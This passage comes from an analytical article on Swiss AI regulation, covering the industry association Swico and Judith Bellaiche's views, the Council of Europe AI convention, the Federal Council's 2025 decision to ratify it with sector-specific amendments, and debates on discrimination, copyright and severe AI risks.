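Only the first is about AI law, and parliament could meet the other three with or without an AI act. Elsewhere in the paper, Swico asks for better cloud infrastructure, a broad 5G network, access to data and a more resilient power supply. It also suggests sandboxes, in which companies can test new products under special conditions. The AI Act also provides for sandboxes, but VISCHER expects them to be "more of a flop" because supervisors who get involved early often slow innovation down.

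### What Bellaiche said about AI

Bellaiche's public statements on AI as head of Swico date mainly from 2020 and early 2021. They concern ethics rather than legislation, and they contain no opinion on the AI Act because the European Commission did not propose it until April 2021.

Mair's article of 5 November 2020 describes Bellaiche as the driving force behind Swico's ethics project. Swico's Digital Ethics Circle had drawn up questions for companies to ask before they accept a contract, about whether the work could enable mass surveillance by the state, discriminate against people, or lead to autonomous weapons or software that judges someone's personality from their face. She said that digitalisation had moved so fast over the previous ten years that ethical considerations had not always had enough room.

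Mair also asked what would happen to members that ignored the rules. Bellaiche replied that sanctions were not a priority and would not have the desired effect at that time. She wanted to raise awareness in the industry first, and thought society should seek a consensus on values before considering sanctions, because values can change from one generation to the next. She was discussing an association's voluntary guidelines, so her answer does not show that she opposed legal penalties. One could still object that society rarely reaches full agreement on values, and that parliaments regularly pass laws without it.

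In February 2021, Swico (2021) devoted the new edition of its House View, a survey of technology trends, to digital ethics. Bellaiche wrote in her foreword that she deliberately treated the subject as part of a discussion about opportunities, and that the young industry had not had time to examine thoroughly whether it matched society's values. The same year, Swico (2021) issued an ethics charter with 24 commitments on handling data, from its collection onwards. The charter is the association's text rather than hers, but it continued the voluntary approach she had defended to Mair.

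An earlier remark by Bellaiche, about Uber, comes closer to regulation. In July 2020, Moneycab quoted her as saying that clinging to rigid definitions did not do justice to the opportunities of digitalisation. The AI Act depends heavily on definitions, such as what counts as an AI system or a provider, so she might have objected to it on similar grounds. This is only a guess, since classifying drivers raises different questions from regulating risky software.

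Like the 2024 paper, Bellaiche emphasized opportunities and voluntary rules. But she admitted that the industry had neglected ethics, whereas Swico later presented the industry's high ethical standards as a reason for lawmakers to hold back. She also ruled out sanctions only for the time being. In a 2021 motion, she asked the government to speak up for Swiss interests while the EU was still writing its AI rules. By July 2024 the AI Act was finished, and Swico asked only that Switzerland add nothing to it.

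## The Council of Europe convention and the Federal Council's choice of 2025

While the EU was finishing its AI Act, Switzerland was helping to write the AI convention of the Council of Europe, of which it is a member. The Council adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. According to *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an*, a summary by the law firm Wenger Vieli, 57 states worked on the text, including non-members such as the United States and Japan. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador at the Federal Office of Communications, chaired the negotiating committee. His office says that Switzerland played a "key role", which seems fair, although a chair has to broker agreement and cannot simply push national wishes.

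### What a state takes on by ratifying

The convention binds states, not companies. A state that ratifies it must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from their design until they go out of use. When a system significantly affects someone's human rights, that person must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the decision. This applies even if the system only "substantially informed" a decision that a human made, whereas the Swiss duty of disclosure covers only fully automated decisions.

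Article 16 requires a framework for managing risks. Bundesamt für Justiz's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), a set of workshop factsheets by the Federal Office of Justice, explains that this means identifying a system's risks, reducing them and documenting the result, then repeating the process later because some risks appear only once many people use the system. The effort should match the likelihood and severity of the harm. The negotiating committee also developed a method called HUDERIA for these assessments, which states can adapt.

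The convention does not ban any use of AI. Each state judges for itself whether a use is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and if so, it must examine whether to prohibit or suspend that use. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. No international court enforces it. States report to a conference of the parties and must organise supervision at home.

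### Public offices and private employers

Negotiators disagreed about how far the convention should cover private companies, and their compromise leaves much of that decision to each state. If a public employment office in Basel uses AI to choose which jobseekers get a training course, the convention's principles and obligations apply in full to the office, and also to any company that runs the software on its behalf. If a private employer in Basel ranks applicants with similar software, Switzerland must still address the risks, but it can either extend the same obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. A voluntary code might count as such a measure, though it would be hard to defend if companies ignored it.

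Swiss law already treats the state and private parties differently. Under the constitution, the state needs a legal basis to restrict a fundamental right and may never violate the right's core. The Bundesamt für Justiz therefore considers an extra ban on particular state uses of AI largely symbolic, since parliament could lift it at any time. This constitutional provision does not apply between private parties, so parliament would have to pass explicit rules to stop companies from using emotion recognition, for example.

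The office also examined whether existing law satisfies Article 16. The Data Protection Act requires companies and federal bodies to assess the impact of data processing that carries a high risk. But that assessment does not cover AI systems that process no personal data, and it does not directly cover discrimination, particularly by private companies. A company that skips the assessment faces no immediate penalty. The data protection commissioner can order the company to carry it out and threaten a fine of up to 250,000 francs, but must first learn of the case. Companies can consult their own data protection adviser instead of the commissioner, so the commissioner very rarely hears from them.

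The office concluded that this assessment alone does not meet the convention's requirements. Swico had argued in July 2024 that Swiss law already largely deals with people's main concerns about AI. That may be true of privacy, but the government's lawyers found a gap on discrimination, the concern most relevant to the applicant in Basel.

### The options before the Federal Council

In 2019 a government working group found existing law sufficient in principle, though it saw a need for action in some fields. On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council ordered a new overview of possible approaches. A coordination group of about 25 federal agencies prepared it, led by the communications office and the foreign ministry's Europe Division. This appears to be the same group that the Federal Council cited in 2021 as a reason to reject Bellaiche's motion. Its members studied 20 countries and found that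 no approach clearly prevailed.

The Federal Office of Communications presented three approaches on 12 February 2025, the second of them in two versions.

| Approach | AI convention | Effect on Swiss law |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | Not ratified | Amendments by topic and sector, no general AI rules |
| Convention, minimum version | Ratified | Heavier duties for the state than for private companies |
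| Convention, extensive version | Ratified | Similar duties for both |
| Convention and EU model | Ratified | Risk-based rules for products containing AI, as in the EU |

The office thought the EU model could make it easier to sell Swiss products with AI components in the EU, but would also mean a high level of regulation in Switzerland. The advantage is uncertain because the EU would not have to accept Swiss certificates even if Switzerland copied its rules. That depends on an agreement to recognise each other's product checks.

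The Federal Council, which did not want a Swiss copy of the EU AI Act, chose the second approach the same day. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page by the communications office OFCOM, Switzerland will incorporate the convention into its law and make any necessary amendments "sector-specific as far as possible". It will limit general rules to central areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection. The government will also add non-binding measures, such as industry agreements.

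The government did not say in its published decision which version of the second approach it prefers. Which version it chooses matters more to the applicant in Basel than the choice between sector laws and a general law. Under the minimum version, the public employment office could face much stricter duties than the private employer, even though the two use similar software and can do similar harm.

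### A signature, a rejected deepfake law and a late draft

Switzerland signed the convention on 27 March 2025, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a newsletter from the law firm Kellerhals Carrard. The signature does not bind the country to the convention's obligations, because Parliament first has to approve the treaty and the accompanying legal changes.

In May 2025 the National Council rejected a 2023 motion on deepfakes by Raphaël Mahaim of the Greens. Opponents of a special law can point to an offence added to the criminal code in September 2023, a few months after Mahaim filed his motion. It covers anyone who uses another person's identity without permission to harm them or gain an unlawful advantage. The Bundesamt für Justiz gives deepfakes as a typical example. But prosecutors have to show that intention, so someone who circulates a fake video as a joke may escape punishment, however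 much damage it does. The vote fits the government's general approach of applying existing law to AI where it can.

The Federal Council had promised a draft law for consultation by the end of 2026. In a consultation, cantons, parties, associations and anyone else can comment before the government sends a bill to parliament. On 28 October 2026 the government moved the consultation to spring 2027 and published two other documents, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026). One, based on a survey of all federal offices, describes current and planned measures in different sectors. The other is a guide for associations and companies that want to write a voluntary AI code.

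The binding part of the Swiss approach is still known only in outline. OFCOM lists transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision as the main areas for legal measures. After the consultation, the Federal Council has to revise the draft and send it through parliament, so it would be quick by Swiss standards for new rules to be in force before 2029.

The delay is only a few months, but it means the voluntary measures come before the law. The Swiss Federal Administration's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) reports that participants from politics, business, academia and civil society broadly welcomed this sequence at a government advisory meeting in February 2026. They reasoned that legislation takes years, so it makes sense to start with what can begin sooner. The meeting looked at self-regulation in the media and energy industries. The government had admitted in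 2023 that it had no overview of AI in the energy supply, so an industry code could at least produce some information there.

Members of parliament are also preparing. Nearly 30 of the 246 founded a group on AI in October 2026, led by Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party, who said that parliament must understand how the technology works before deciding on its rules. The American software company Salesforce and SwissAI, an association of AI users, support the group, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026). Companies thus have another way to reach legislators before the draft is published, one that doesn't require an association's director to sit in the National Council, as Swico's did until 2023.

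### What the decision meant for Swico

The Federal Council gave Swico most of what it had asked for in July 2024. Switzerland would not copy the EU AI Act, and self-regulation would have an official place alongside the law. The wider business federation economiesuisse welcomed the decision on the day it came out, particularly the industry agreements. Its reasoning was close to Swico's, and it did not want lawmakers to restrict the technology in advance to prevent problems.

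Two parts of the decision could still trouble Swico. The convention requires risk assessments for AI as such, and if Switzerland extends them to private companies, the result will resemble the AI technology law that Swico opposed. Switzerland could also end up with the "Swiss finish" that Swico wanted to avoid, because the Zurich company might have to assess its recruitment software under both the EU's rules and a Swiss method, unless the draft accepts the EU assessment. The Bundesamt für Justiz has identified a different risk of duplication, between the new assessment and the existing one for data protection.

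Copyright has been a more immediate dispute. In December 2024 Petra Gössi, an FDP.The Liberals member of the Council of States, filed a motion to protect intellectual property from misuse by AI. It would have required AI providers to get rights holders' permission before using journalism and other protected works. The Council of States passed it in March 2025. The National Council preferred a softer text that also considered Switzerland's interests as a place for AI research and business.

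Publishers argue for requiring permission because AI services can answer a reader's question with material from an article, leaving the reader no reason to visit the newspaper's site. AI researchers object that nobody can ask every author on the internet, and that a strict Swiss rule would mostly hurt developers in Switzerland. Swico had an obvious interest in the researchers' argument, since it had asked for better access to data in its 2024 paper.

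A related bill would make large online platforms pay media companies for using their content. Netzwoche's *Parlament will KI-Anbieter in die Pflicht nehmen* (2025) reports that both chambers sent the bill back to the Federal Council with instructions to examine how AI affects search engines, platforms and payment for journalism. Swico followed the bill in its review of the spring session, *Sessionsrückblick Frühjahrssession 2026* (2026). Parliament took the sector-specific approach here by asking for AI to be regulated within an existing law. This could lead to more duties for AI companies, so Swico cannot count on the approach to keep regulation light.

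### The case for stronger rules

AlgorithmWatch CH, a non-profit organisation that studies how algorithms affect people, led a broad coalition in 2024 that called on the Federal Council to act against discrimination by AI. The Social Democrats raised similar concerns that September. The Federal Office of Communications cited two signs of growing demand for clearer law, the coalition's appeal and a postulate by Marcel Dobler of FDP.The Liberals, who wanted to remove uncertainty and promote innovation.

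Discrimination is hard to address sector by sector. A biased system can disadvantage the same person when they apply for a job, a flat, a loan and insurance, and parliament would have to amend several laws to cover all of these. Defenders of the Federal Council can reply that it allowed for general rules on fundamental rights and put non-discrimination on its list. That is a good answer only if the draft covers private companies, because rules that bind mainly the state would leave the gap critics pointed to, which affects most applicants.

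By autumn 2026 the debate had widened to dangers from the most capable AI models. Switzerland will host an international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, called in July 2026 for international rules that are as lean as possible, according to the news report *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026). In October, National Council members from every parliamentary group urged the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit, Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* for the news site Watson.

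The Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues went further in a motion filed that autumn, asking the Federal Council to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty to control severe risks from particularly capable AI. The Federal Council shares part of the concern but opposes the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

Neither the convention nor amending sector laws suits such risks well. The convention mainly protects individual rights and democratic institutions, and a model that could help someone attack a power grid does not belong to any one sector. Rösti's preference for lean rules has a practical basis, because large powers are more likely to sign a short treaty than a demanding one. But a short treaty can still contain a few strict obligations, so this is a weak argument against de Ventura's request.

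### The outcome beside Bellaiche's requests

No public statement by Bellaiche on the AI convention or the Federal Council's 2025 decision is known. Her requests in parliament date from 2021 and 2022, but they can still be compared with what happened.

| What Bellaiche asked for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A Swiss position on European digital regulation | The government has one on AI, adopted after the EU had passed its AI Act |
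| Clear responsibility within the government | Settled for AI |
| Active involvement as a trading partner | Prominent in the Council of Europe, with no comparable role in the EU's law |
| Protection from the EU's scanning of private messages | Not part of the AI decision |

The second request has the clearest result. According to the Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence*, the Federal Office of Justice drafts the bill, the communications office prepares the non-binding measures and the foreign ministry's Directorate of International Law handles international regulation. The Federal Council divided the work this way on its own initiative, since the Council of States had rejected her motion in autumn 2023.

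The government now has a position, which was Bellaiche's first request, but it came too late to influence the EU's AI Act as she had wanted. The Federal Council ordered its overview about two weeks before EU negotiators agreed on the act, and made its decision more than a year after they agreed. She feared that Switzerland would simply copy the finished EU law, but it has not done so for AI.

The third request is the hardest to judge. Switzerland helped to shape international AI rules, and did so as chair, which in one sense is more than Bellaiche had asked for. But this was in the Council of Europe, where Switzerland is a full member, and her motion was about influence on the EU. The Federal Council has asked its officials to consider compatibility with the country's main trading partners when planning the non-binding measures. That should help exporters, but it means adapting to other countries'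 rules, whereas Bellaiche had wanted a say in them.
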